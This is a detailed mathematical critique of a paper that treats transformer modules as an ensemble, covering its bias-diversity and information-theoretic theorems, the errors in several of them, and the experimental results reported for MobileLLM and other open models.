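$$\mathbb{E}_D[(\bar f-y)^2] = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(\mathbb{E}_D[f_i]-y)^2}_{\text{average statistical bias}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_D[(f_i-\mathbb{E}_D[f_i])^2]}_{\text{average variance}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2\Big]}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

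Variance compares a member with itself across training sets, while diversity compares different members within the same draw. Consider three ensembles of two models each, with a correct answer of 20 and two equally likely draws of the training data:

| Ensemble | Predictions, draw 1 | Predictions, draw 2 | Average statistical bias | Average variance | Diversity | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
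| Members move in opposite directions | 22, 20 | 20, 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Members move together | 22, 22 | 20, 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Members never change | 18, 22 | 18, 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have equally accurate and equally variable members, and differ only in whether the members err at the same time. In the third, the predictions don't depend on the training data, so the variance is zero, yet the diversity is 4 and cancels the members' errors completely. According to Wood and colleagues, diversity can't exceed the average variance if all the members are the same kind of model. This limit doesn't apply to the third ensemble because its members differ systematically.

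A trained transformer is closest to the third ensemble because its modules differ in position and role within one network. Kamigaito and colleagues compute the spread within a single trained model and call it diversity. Wood and colleagues, who use the terms more strictly, would call this spread ambiguity and define diversity as the average ambiguity over repeated training.

### Modules as members of the ensemble

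To apply the identity, Kamigaito and colleagues replace the models' predictions with the modules' contributions $u_i$. They compare the mean contribution $\bar u$ with a list of "true" logits $\hat u$, and average over the vocabulary $V$ as well as over the $n$ modules. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}(\hat u_v - \bar u_v)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\frac1n\sum_i(\hat u_v - u_{i,v})^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\frac1n\sum_i(\bar u_v - u_{i,v})^2}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

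The proof consists of a citation to Krogh and Vedelsby and the remark that equal weights of $1/n$ satisfy their condition. This is enough because the identity holds for each vocabulary item, and therefore for the average over all of them.

In the earlier example with three modules and two tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon", the mean contribution is (0.9, 0.1). With a target of (1, 0), the terms are:

| | Contribution | Squared distance from target | Squared distance from mean | Difference |
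|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Module 2 | (1.0, −0.2) | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Module 3 | (1.5, 0.1) | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Average | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1833 | 0.1733 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the diversity, 0.1733, from the bias, 0.1833, leaves an error of 0.01. This matches the error calculated directly, since the mean misses the target by 0.1 on each token and 0.1² = 0.01. The best module has twice this error, and the modules' average error is about 18 times as large.

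Theorem 1 then groups the modules by type. If $|E|$, $|M|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of embedding, MLP and attention modules,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{|E|}{n}\,\text{bias}_E + \frac{|M|}{n}\,\text{bias}_M + \frac{|A|}{n}\,\text{bias}_A ,$$

and diversity splits in the same way. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP modules matter most because there are so many of them, and that the embedding may matter more in small models. Its weight of 1/65 in a model with 32 blocks rises to 1/33 in one with 16. These weights only count modules, however. A single module with very large scores can still dominate either total.

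Bias minus diversity for one type of module isn't that type's squared error, since it can be negative. If module 2 in the example is the attention module, its difference is −0.03. The difference is below the ensemble's error when a module pulls the mean towards the target, as modules 2 and 3 do, and above it when the module pulls the mean away. Krogh and Vedelsby show that with the best possible weights, the difference is the same for every member with nonzero weight. The differences are unequal in the example, so shifting a little weight from module 1 to the others would reduce the error, although a standard transformer has no such weights to adjust.

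### A sum judged as an average

Replacing the sum with the mean leaves the top token unchanged but changes the error. The calculations from here on are not from the paper by Kamigaito and colleagues, but a reader can check them by hand. The example model's actual logits, (2.7, 0.3), have a squared error of 1.49 against the target of (1, 0), while the mean has an error of 0.01.

We can match the two scales by dividing the target as well. If the logits should equal $T$, the mean contribution should equal $T/n$, and

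$$\Big(T - \sum_i u_i\Big)^2 = n^2\Big(\frac{T}{n} - \bar u\Big)^2 .$$

If (3, 0) is the right target for the sum, then (1, 0) is the right target for the mean, and the error of the sum is 0.09, nine times that of the mean. In a model with 65 modules, the error of the sum is 4,225 times that of the mean, and each contribution has to be compared with 1/65 of the correct logits.

On this reading, a module has low bias if it supplies an equal share of the answer, but a model can be correct without equal shares. Suppose the correct logits are (3, 0). In one model, each of three modules contributes (1, 0). In another, one module contributes (3, 0) and the other two contribute nothing. Both models output the correct logits, but bias and diversity are both 0 in the first model and both 1 in the second.

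Training a transformer does not directly favour the first arrangement. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, distinguish training an ensemble's members separately from training them as a unit. Suppose the target is 4, five networks' outputs average 3, and one of the networks outputs 8. Training that network on its own error lowers its output towards 4, which moves the mean further from the target. Training it on the error of the mean raises its output, further from the target, because the mean is too low. Transformers are trained in the second way. The loss depends on the modules' contributions only through their total, so every contribution gets the same direct correction, however far it is from the target.

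Wood and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with boosting, a technique that trains each new model to correct the errors of the previous ones. The average bias of these models is hard to interpret because they aren't meant to perform well alone.

### Many targets for one prediction

The true logits are also not unique, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For instance, (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both give "Paris" a probability of 73 per cent, but the mean contribution in the example has an error of 0.01 against the first and 0.26 against the second. If only the top token matters, even more targets are possible. The target (2, 0) also puts "Paris" first, but the error against it is 0.61 and the bias is 0.783. Diversity is 0.173 for all three targets because it doesn't depend on the target. If the target is a probability of 1 for the correct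 token, no finite logits can produce it, since softmax gives every other token a probability above zero.

Adding a constant to all of a module's scores also leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, adding 1 to both of module 1's scores and subtracting 1 from both of module 3's doesn't change the logits, but it raises the bias from 0.183 to 0.517 and the diversity from 0.173 to 0.507. One could prevent this by first subtracting from each contribution its own average over the vocabulary.

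Kamigaito and colleagues recognise that there are infinitely many true logits, so in their experiments they compare probabilities with a list that has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other. They compute the error from the softmax of the mean contribution, and the bias from the softmax of each contribution separately. This gives a single target, but the identity no longer holds exactly, because the softmax of a mean is not the mean of the softmaxes. In the example, the error becomes 0.096 and the bias 0.132. The change from logits to probabilities applies only to these two quantities. If the diversity is still the 0.173 computed from the logits, bias minus diversity is −0.042, which can't be a squared error.

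The theory of Wood and colleagues contains a version that suits language models better. It uses cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. An exact identity exists for this loss if one combines the members by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. This is equivalent to averaging their logits. With $q_i$ for the members' probabilities, $\bar q$ for the combined ones and $c$ for the correct token,

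$$-\ln \bar q(c) = \frac1n\sum_i \big(-\ln q_i(c)\big) - \frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, q_i),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

To apply this to a transformer, we can multiply each contribution by $n$ before taking its softmax, so that the mean of the scaled contributions equals the model's logits. In the example, the members' average loss is then 0.360 and their disagreement is 0.273. Subtracting the disagreement from the average loss gives 0.087, the loss of the full model, which assigns "Paris" a probability of 92 per cent. This version has a definite target, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it. However, it still treats every module as a separate predictor, so it doesn't solve the problem of equal shares.

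Kamigaito and colleagues don't use the cross-entropy version. They list as a limitation that their squared-error split applies to logits, and that there may be a gap for tasks that depend on the probabilities, such as estimating a model's confidence.

### When more diversity helps

More diversity lowers the error only if bias doesn't rise by as much. Kamigaito and colleagues read the minus sign in front of diversity as suggesting that more diverse layers make better predictions. But when a constant was moved from module 3 to module 1 in the example, diversity almost tripled and bias rose by exactly as much as diversity did, so the error stayed the same. Any change that moves scores from one module to another without changing the total likewise changes bias and diversity by equal amounts.

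Krogh and Vedelsby stated the condition in 1994, and one of their experiments shows why it matters. They trained five networks on 200 examples of the square wave, withholding a different 40 from each network to make the networks differ more. Over 12 runs, the ensemble's average error was about the same as with no examples withheld, so the extra disagreement at best made up for the harm of training each network on fewer examples. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

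Wood and colleagues found that diversity tracks performance well only when the quality of the members stays fixed. When they added more decision trees to an ensemble that classified handwritten digits, diversity explained over 99 per cent of the variation in how far the ensemble outperformed its average member. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, which changes how good each tree is, the figure dropped to 59 per cent. They also compared ensembles of small neural networks, with 20 hidden units each, and larger ones, with 100 each. The small networks were much more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks did better because its members were better. Comparing transformers of different sizes has the same problem, since the modules change along with their number.

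The link between diversity and accuracy is weaker still if accuracy means the share of correct answers. Suppose 60 per cent of an ensemble's members vote for "Paris", 40 per cent vote for "Lyon", and the majority wins. If "Paris" is correct, combining the votes lowers the error rate from 0.4 for the average member to 0 for the ensemble. If "Lyon" is correct, it raises the error rate from 0.6 to 1. The members disagree equally in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that no way of combining the votes avoids this dependence on the correct answer. A transformer adds scores instead of counting votes, but if we judge it by its top token, a larger spread among its modules doesn't guarantee more correct answers either.

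### Zero bias and zero diversity

Kamigaito and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that diversity approaches zero as bias does, both overall and separately for the embedding, the MLP modules and the attention modules. They infer that diversity helps little when every layer is already accurate and becomes more important when the layers are inaccurate. They add that a large bias doesn't guarantee a large diversity.

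The claim about the whole set of modules is correct. If the bias is zero, every contribution equals the target, so their mean does too, and no contribution deviates from the mean. The paper proves it this way, but it also follows because the ambiguity never exceeds the average error.

The claims about single module types don't follow. The paper extends its proof to them with the word "similarly", but it measures a type's diversity from the mean of all modules, which modules of other types can change. Suppose one vocabulary item has a target of 1, an MLP output of 1 and an attention output of 0. The MLP's bias is 0, but the overall mean is 0.5, so the MLP's diversity is 0.25. The claims would hold if the paper measured each type's spread around that type's own mean, but the total diversity would then need another term for the distances between the types.

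The limit may also matter little in practice. Zero bias would require every module to contribute the same scores, each an equal share of the target. There is no reason to expect this, even approximately, in a network whose modules perform different functions. Kamigaito and colleagues observe that bias rarely approaches zero in real models.

### A target that varies

Theorem 3 is meant to show why bias and diversity are hard to improve separately. It adapts a result from Brown and colleagues, who connected the ambiguity identity to an older decomposition of ensemble error into bias, variance and covariance. (An equivalent formula appears in Markowitz's work on investment portfolios from 1952, where combining assets that don't rise and fall together reduces risk.) Averaged over training sets, the two parts of the ambiguity identity become

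$$\text{average error} = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \Omega, \qquad \text{diversity} = \Omega - \Big[\frac1n\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\overline{\text{cov}}\Big].$$

Here $\overline{\text{bias}}$ is the average signed error of the members' expected predictions, and $\overline{\text{var}}$ and $\overline{\text{cov}}$ are their average variance and covariance. The shared term $\Omega$ is the average variance plus the average squared distance of the members' expected predictions from the ensemble's. In the first two ensembles of two models above, $\overline{\text{bias}}^2$, $\Omega$ and the variance are all 1. The covariance is −1 when the members move in opposite directions, which gives a diversity of 1, and +1 when they move together, which gives a diversity of 0. Because $\Omega$ appears in both equations, Brown and colleagues conclude that one can't maximise diversity without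 affecting the rest of the error.

Kamigaito and colleagues keep these formulas but replace the average over training sets with an average over vocabulary items. This breaks the first equation. Brown and colleagues derive it for one question at a time, so the target is a fixed number while the predictions vary. They note that noise in the answers adds a further term for its variance. Over the vocabulary, the target varies too, because it is high for the correct token and low for others, and it varies together with the contributions. Repeating the derivation with a varying target gives

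$$\text{bias} = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \Omega + \mathrm{Var}(\hat u) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar u, \hat u),$$

with the variance and covariance taken over the vocabulary. Theorem 3 lacks the last two terms.

The problem appears even with a single layer that matches the target exactly. If the layer's contribution and the target are both (1, −1), the bias is 0, but the formula of Theorem 3 gives 1. Contribution and target both average 0 over the vocabulary, so $\overline{\text{bias}}$ is 0, while the variance and hence $\Omega$ are 1. Adding the missing terms, 1 and −2, gives the correct value of 0. In the three-module example, the formula gives 0.333 instead of 0.183, and the missing terms are 0.25 and −0.40. The formula for diversity gives the correct 0.173 because diversity doesn't involve the target.

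Because of this mistake, subtracting the theorem's diversity from its bias gives an error of $\overline{\text{bias}}^2$ plus the variance of the mean contribution over the vocabulary. This error would be zero for a model that can't tell "Paris" from "Lyon" because it gives every token the same score, as long as that score equals the target's average.

The proof of Theorem 3 has two steps. The first is the claim that Krogh and Vedelsby's identity is a sufficient condition for the decomposition of Brown and colleagues, and the second is the inference that Theorem 3 therefore holds because Theorem 2 does. The identity does lead to that decomposition when the target is fixed, but the proof doesn't cover averaging over the vocabulary instead.

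The general idea of a trade-off doesn't depend on Theorem 3. Rearranging Theorem 1 gives bias = error + diversity, so if the error stays the same, bias and diversity must rise and fall together. Kamigaito and colleagues report this kind of pattern in their experiments, with a trade-off where performance doesn't improve and none where it does. They explain it by the single shared term in Theorem 3, but Theorem 1 is enough if bias, error and diversity are all on the same scale.

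The corrected formula also shows that a model can reduce its bias without losing diversity by making its contributions follow the target more closely. In the three-module example, adding (0.1, −0.1) to every contribution moves their mean onto the target. The distances between the contributions don't change, so the diversity stays at 0.1733, while the bias falls from 0.1833 to 0.1733 and the error falls to zero.

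## Redundancy between layers and the return on added depth

Squared-error diversity measures how far apart the layers' scores are, not how much each layer adds to the others. If one layer's score is always exactly twice another's, the scores differ, but we can calculate either from the other. Kamigaito and colleagues use information theory to study what more layers would add. They argue that added layers help only if they are diverse, and that the benefit of adding more shrinks. They connect this to scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models get larger. The argument for diminishing returns is valid, but it needs an assumption that transformers don't satisfy.

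### Copies and complements

The entropy of a variable $Y$, such as the correct answer to a question, measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If "Paris" and "Lyon" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after we learn $X$. The mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, is how much learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ on average.

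Total correlation, also called multi-information, measures how strongly several variables depend on one another:

$$\mathrm{TC}(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

It is zero if the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be either city, and each of two layers outputs a 0 or a 1. In the first case, both layers output 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon". In the second, each output is a separate coin flip, and the answer is "Paris" exactly when the outputs differ (the exclusive-or function). In bits, this gives:

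| | Information in layer 1 | Information in layer 2 | Information in both | Total correlation | Total correlation given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A layer that only copies an earlier one adds no information about the answer. When the answer is the exclusive-or of two layers' outputs, neither layer is useful alone, but together they determine it. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) describes the information in the first case as redundant and in the second as synergistic.

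### The split into relevancy and redundancy

The table's columns are the ingredients of a general formula. Write $U$ for all the layers' contributions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ together. Their joint information about the answer is $H(U) - H(U|Y)$. By the definition of total correlation, $H(U)$ is the sum of the separate entropies minus $\mathrm{TC}(U)$, and the same is true of $H(U|Y)$ if we condition every term on $Y$. Subtracting gives

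$$I(U;Y) = \underbrace{\sum_i I(u_i;Y)}_{\text{relevancy}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}(U|Y)}_{\text{conditional redundancy}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}(U)}_{\text{redundancy}} .$$

For the copies this is 2 + 0 − 1, and for exclusive-or it is 0 + 1 − 0. Kamigaito and colleagues call the sum of the last two terms the information-theoretic diversity, which is −1 for the copies and +1 for exclusive-or.

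*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems* (Brown, 2009) derived the split for ensembles, and *Multi-information Ensemble Diversity* (Zhou and Li, 2010) put it into the simpler form with total correlations. Brown's version adds up a separate term for every pair of members, every group of three and so on, which shows that comparing members two at a time can miss part of their diversity. For example, if the answer is whether an odd number of three coin flips came up heads, any two flips give no information about it, but all three determine it.

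Brown also pointed out that conditional redundancy has a plus sign in the formula. Strong correlation between members among cases with the same answer therefore counts in an ensemble's favour, although people who build ensembles usually want weakly correlated members. In a small experiment on breast cancer data, Brown tracked the pairwise terms for two ways of building an ensemble. With AdaBoost, a form of boosting, the members' average relevancy fell as the ensemble grew, but so did their redundancy, which compensated. With bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the data, relevancy stayed nearly constant and diversity very low, and the ensemble did poorly on test data.

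According to Kamigaito and colleagues, relevancy corresponds to the bias of the earlier split, and information-theoretic diversity to its diversity. The correspondence is loose because mutual information depends on whether we could infer the right answer from a layer's output, not on whether the layer favours that answer. For example, Chang and colleagues found a component that classified only 12 per cent of film reviews correctly. If the two labels were equally common and its errors fell evenly on both, its predictions would contain 0.47 bits of information about the label, as much as those of a component that is right 88 per cent of the time, but its bias would be far worse. Brown avoided calling relevancy "accuracy" for a related reason, since whether the information leads to correct answers depends on how the ensemble combines its members.

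### Bounds on the error

Theorem 4 of Kamigaito and colleagues takes over this split together with two bounds on the error rate. With $k$ possible answers,

$$\frac{H(Y) - I(U;Y) - 1}{\log_2 k} \;\le\; P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \frac{H(Y) - I(U;Y)}{2}.$$

The lower bound is a simplified form of Fano's inequality (1961), and the upper bound comes from Hellman and Raviv (1970). Both bounds decrease as joint information increases.

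The simplified lower bound is useless for questions with two possible answers. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, point out that it can never be positive for such questions, because the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 bit. In an example from Brown, 0.4 bits remain and the lowest possible error rate lies between 0.079 and 0.2. The 0.079 comes from Fano's original inequality, whereas the simplified bound would give −0.6. Five of the eight tasks in Kamigaito and colleagues' experiments have only two possible answers.

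A more serious limitation of the upper bound is that it holds only for the best possible way of turning the contributions into an answer, while the lower bound holds for any way. Brown's slides therefore state the bounds for the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible predictor. In a transformer, the predictor is fixed at this stage because the model always adds the contributions.

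Suppose each of two layers adds either +1 or −1 to the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon", at random, and "Paris" is correct exactly when the signs differ. The contributions determine the answer, so the upper bound is zero. But their sum is 0 when "Paris" is correct and +2 or −2 when "Lyon" is. If the model breaks ties at random, it is right half the time, no better than guessing.

Morishita and colleagues call the information lost in this step the combination loss. They define it as $H(Y|\hat Y) - H(Y|U)$, where $\hat Y$ is the final prediction, and it equals one bit in the example. They tested 16 ensembles of 15 fine-tuned language models each on eight classification tasks, using four ways of producing the members and four ways of combining them. When the members came from five different types of model, a majority vote made 6.5 per cent fewer errors than the best single model, while a learned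 weighting of the same members' predictions made 11.9 per cent fewer, although the members' joint information was the same in both cases.

Across the 16 ensembles, improvements in Zhou and Li's lower bound had a correlation of −0.24 with improvements in the error rate. After Morishita and colleagues tightened the bound and subtracted the combination loss, the correlation was 0.98. This close match with accuracy is partly built into the measure, because subtracting the combination loss from the joint information leaves $H(Y) - H(Y|\hat Y)$, the information in the final prediction itself. The failure of the uncorrected bound is more informative. It also did not capture how accuracy levelled off beyond about 15 members, whereas Kamigaito and colleagues try to explain a similar levelling-off in transformers from joint information alone.

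Training may keep the combination loss small in a transformer, since it adjusts every module to suit the sum of their contributions. It probably doesn't remove the loss entirely, because Chang and colleagues got more accurate answers from the same components' contributions by learning new weights for them.

### When each layer adds less than the last

A function of a set is submodular if adding an element to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. For any sets of layers $A \subseteq B$ and a layer $u$ outside both,

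$$f(A \cup \{u\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{u\}) - f(B).$$

Theorem 7 states that joint information is submodular if the layers are independent given the answer, so that once we know the answer, one layer's contribution gives no further clue to another's. The proof is short. Adding $u$ to the set $U$ raises the joint information by

$$I(u;Y|U) = H(u|U) - H(u|Y,U).$$

Under the assumption, the last term is $H(u|Y)$ whatever other layers are in the set. The term before it can only shrink as the set grows, since more layers make $u$ easier to predict, so the gain shrinks too.

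Suppose each layer predicts one of two equally likely answers and is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the other layers' errors. A majority vote is then the best way to combine these predictions, so combination loss adds nothing to its error rate.

| Layers | Joint information (bits) | Added by the last layer | Upper bound on the error | Error of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
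| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.361 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.182 | 0.270 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

Under the same assumption, both bounds on the error fall by smaller and smaller amounts with each added layer (Theorem 8), because the joint information appears in them with a minus sign. But the error itself need not behave this way. In the table, the second layer doesn't lower the error, because a second vote can only agree with the first or produce a tie, while the third layer cuts it by almost half.

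The assumption that layers are independent given the answer also changes what diversity means. It makes conditional redundancy zero, so the information-theoretic diversity equals minus the redundancy and can never be positive. Layers can at best avoid repeating one another, and together they can't provide more information about the answer than the sum of what each provides separately.

### Layers that read other layers

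The outputs of a transformer's modules are unlikely to be independent given the answer, because later modules take the outputs of earlier ones as input. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" both lead to "Paris", but they produce different outputs in the early modules, and these differences can affect the later modules even though the answer is the same. The compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed is direct evidence of this dependence.

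The assumption fails for MLP modules. An MLP's output at a given position is a fixed function of the sum of the earlier modules' outputs there, so those outputs determine it exactly and $H(u|Y,U)$ is zero. (This ignores the shared scale of the final normalisation, which later modules also affect.) Theorem 7 requires this term to equal $H(u|Y)$, which is zero only if the MLP produces the same output for every prompt with the same answer.

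Without independence, returns can increase. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first layer writes the answer plus a random disturbance that is also +1 or −1. A second layer writes the negative of the disturbance, much like the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues studied. The first layer's output contains half a bit about the answer, because it is 0 half the time, and the second layer's output alone contains no information about it. Together they contain the full bit, which the model recovers by adding them. So the first layer adds half a bit on its own but a whole bit when the second is already included, which violates submodularity.

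Kamigaito and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes "a kind of lower bound", and expect conditional redundancy to be above zero in real models. Dropping conditional redundancy from the split does leave a valid lower bound on the joint information. *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) uses this bound to train a network with several classifiers at different depths, with a penalty for redundancy between them. The bound is always submodular, even for dependent layers, but it shows little about how the joint information grows. In the example with the disturbance, adding the second layer lowers the bound from half a bit to zero, while the true joint information rises from half a bit to one.

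### Can adding a layer reduce the information?

Theorem 5 says that relevancy, redundancy and conditional redundancy never fall as layers are added, but that information-theoretic diversity and the joint information can go either way. The claim about diversity is correct, as the copies and the exclusive-or example show. The claim about joint information is wrong. The check takes one line, using the chain rule for mutual information:

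$$I(U,u;Y) = I(U;Y) + I(u;Y|U).$$

Conditional mutual information can't be negative, so adding a variable to a fixed set never reduces the information the set carries about the answer. Before using the independence assumption, the paper's proof of Theorem 7 derives the same expression and notes that it is never negative, which contradicts the paper's Theorem 5.

The mistake is in how the paper interprets its other formula for the gain, $I(u;Y) + I(u;U|Y) - I(u;U)$. It claims that this is zero or negative when the layers depend on each other but are independent given the answer. The middle term is zero in that case, but the layers are then related only through the answer. This means $u$ can't share more information with the other layers than with the answer, so the gain can't be negative. With two voting layers that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the gain from the second is 0.278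 − 0.096, or 0.182 bits.

Theorem 6 depends entirely on this claim, so it fails too. According to the theorem, the two error bounds can rise as well as fall when layers are added, but both can only fall or stay the same, with or without independence.

Accuracy can still fall. Within one model, adding another term to the sum may give the wrong token the highest score, even though the set of contributions has lost no information. Across models, the chain rule doesn't apply. Training a 40-block model gives it different weights throughout than a 32-block model has, so none of its contributions need match those of the smaller model, and it can perform worse.

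Kamigaito and colleagues test these theorems by comparing the accuracy of separately trained models with different numbers of layers. They take a drop in accuracy at greater depth as a sign that conditional redundancy is above zero. But conditional redundancy is a positive term in the split, so increasing it while the other terms stay the same increases the information about the answer. The models also differ in their training data and methods, which could explain a drop just as well.

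They don't calculate any of the information terms for a real transformer, and say that doing so would require approximations or further assumptions. Their tests use up to 2,000 questions per task, and a layer's contribution is a long list of numbers that will hardly ever repeat exactly. If we estimated the terms by counting frequencies, each list would occur with one question and one answer, and nearly every layer would seem to contain complete information about the label. Morishita and colleagues reduced this problem by using only each model's predicted label, but they still needed an approximation to handle 15 models at once.

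### No particular scaling curve

Kamigaito and colleagues describe their result as consistent with scaling laws, in which they say performance converges logarithmically as the number of parameters grows. Scaling studies more often fit a power law to the loss. Diminishing returns are consistent with either curve and with many others. Even if the layers are independent given the answer, the theory allows very different kinds of growth. In the voting example, each of the first few added layers removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, so the uncertainty decays almost exponentially. If the answer consisted of 20 independent bits and each layer supplied a different one, the information would grow linearly up to the twentieth layer and then stop growing. If all the layers were copies, it would stop growing after the first. The joint information can't follow a logarithm indefinitely,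 because a logarithm has no upper limit and the information can't exceed $H(Y)$.

To extend the argument from layers to parameters, Kamigaito and colleagues also assume that the number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers, though they acknowledge that the width of the stream also affects the parameter count and that some models reuse layers. To account for width, they suggest applying the argument to neurons instead of layers. A model's logits split exactly into neuron terms, but widening a model means training a new one, so this again compares two unrelated sets of contributions.

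The joint information also does not reflect much of what extra depth can do. In the earlier example, two layers each add +1 or −1 to the gap, and "Paris" is correct when the signs differ. If a later MLP adds +3 when the signs differ and −3 when they match, the gap becomes +3 whenever "Paris" is correct and −1 or −5 whenever "Lyon" is. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent, but the joint information stays at 1 bit.

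## What bias and diversity measurements on language models found

Kamigaito and colleagues tested their theorems on 16 open language models from the MobileLLM, Llama, Phi and Mistral families. The smallest is MobileLLM-125M, which has 125 million parameters and is designed to run on phones and similar devices, and the largest is Microsoft's phi-4, with 14.7 billion. The models have between 33 and 129 modules.

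Each model answered up to 2,000 questions on each of eight classification tasks. AG News (identifying the topic of a news story) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions) have four possible answers, and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) has three. The other five have two: BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), QQP (whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), RTE (whether a text supports a claim), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The models could choose only among a task's possible answers, so softmax ran over two to four words instead of the whole vocabulary.

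Kamigaito and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in May 2025 and revised it in June. A third-party index of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it as rejected. In the abstract submitted there, they wrote that the experiments "empirically confirm the theoretical properties derived in this study". The rejection is weak evidence against the paper, because most papers were rejected. ICLR (2026) reported decisions on 13,763 papers, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) counted 8,418 rejections, about 61 per cent. The paper's published numbers give more specific reasons for doubt.

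### Errors close to those of a uniform guess

Kamigaito and colleagues compute error and bias from softmax probabilities. They set a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, then average the squared differences from these targets over the answer options.

A guess that gives each of $k$ options the same probability has an error of $(k-1)/k^2$ on this measure, whichever answer is correct. Multiplied by 100, as in the paper, this is 25.0 for two options, 22.2 for three and 18.75 for four. The paper gives full figures for its MobileLLM models. In the table, the first number in each pair is for MobileLLM-125M and the second for a version that uses each set of weights more than once:

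| Task | Uniform guess | Error | Bias | Diversity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 18.75 | 18.5 / 18.7 | 18.6 / 18.7 | 6.2 / 1.3 | 49.4 / 47.9 |
| ARC | 18.75 | 18.7 / 18.7 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 27.2 / 28.4 |
| BoolQ | 25.0 | 24.9 / 25.0 | 25.1 / 25.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 | 62.6 / 62.7 |
| MNLI | 22.2 | 22.3 / 22.2 | 22.4 / 22.3 | 8.1 / 0.8 | 30.4 / 30.4 |
| QQP | 25.0 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 25.7 / 25.2 | 20.3 / 2.3 | 43.8 / 34.8 |
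| RTE | 25.0 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 25.2 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 1.5 | 50.9 / 52.7 |
| SST-2 | 25.0 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 21.8 / 2.6 | 53.1 / 55.4 |
| WiC | 25.0 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 25.3 / 25.0 | 13.1 / 1.1 | 53.0 / 52.7 |
| Average | 23.1 | 23.0 / 23.1 | 23.3 / 23.1 | 12.2 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 45.6 |

Every error in the table is within 0.3 of a uniform guess's error. The small models' poor performance on most of the tasks only partly explains this. On AG News, MobileLLM-125M was right 49.4 per cent of the time, about twice as often as chance. If it had given its predicted topic a probability of 49.4 per cent and split the rest evenly among the other topics, its error would have been 16.8 instead of 18.5.

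The likely cause is the step from sum to mean. MobileLLM-125M has 61 modules, so taking the mean divides its logits by 61 before softmax. Suppose such a model always favours one of two answers by 3 logits. Its own softmax gives that answer a probability of 95 per cent, but the softmax of the mean contribution gives it only 51 per cent. The error then hardly depends on how often the model is right:

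| Correct answers | Error from the model's logits | Error from the mean contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5 | 25.0 |
| 75% | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| 90% | 9.3 | 24.0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 23.8 |

A perfect model and a coin flip differ by only 1.2 points on this measure. One could avoid this problem by computing the error from the model's actual logits, or by multiplying each contribution by the number of modules, as in the cross-entropy version of the split.

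### Diversity on a different scale

The reported numbers don't satisfy the identity that error equals average bias minus average diversity. For MobileLLM-125M, the average bias is 23.3 and the average diversity is 12.2, so the error should be 11.1, but the reported error is 23.0. On SST-2 the same subtraction gives 3.2, an implausibly low error for a model that was right 53 per cent of the time.

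The likely reason is that Kamigaito and colleagues still computed diversity from the logits. They say they adapted Chang and colleagues' code and will release their version, which would show whether they did.

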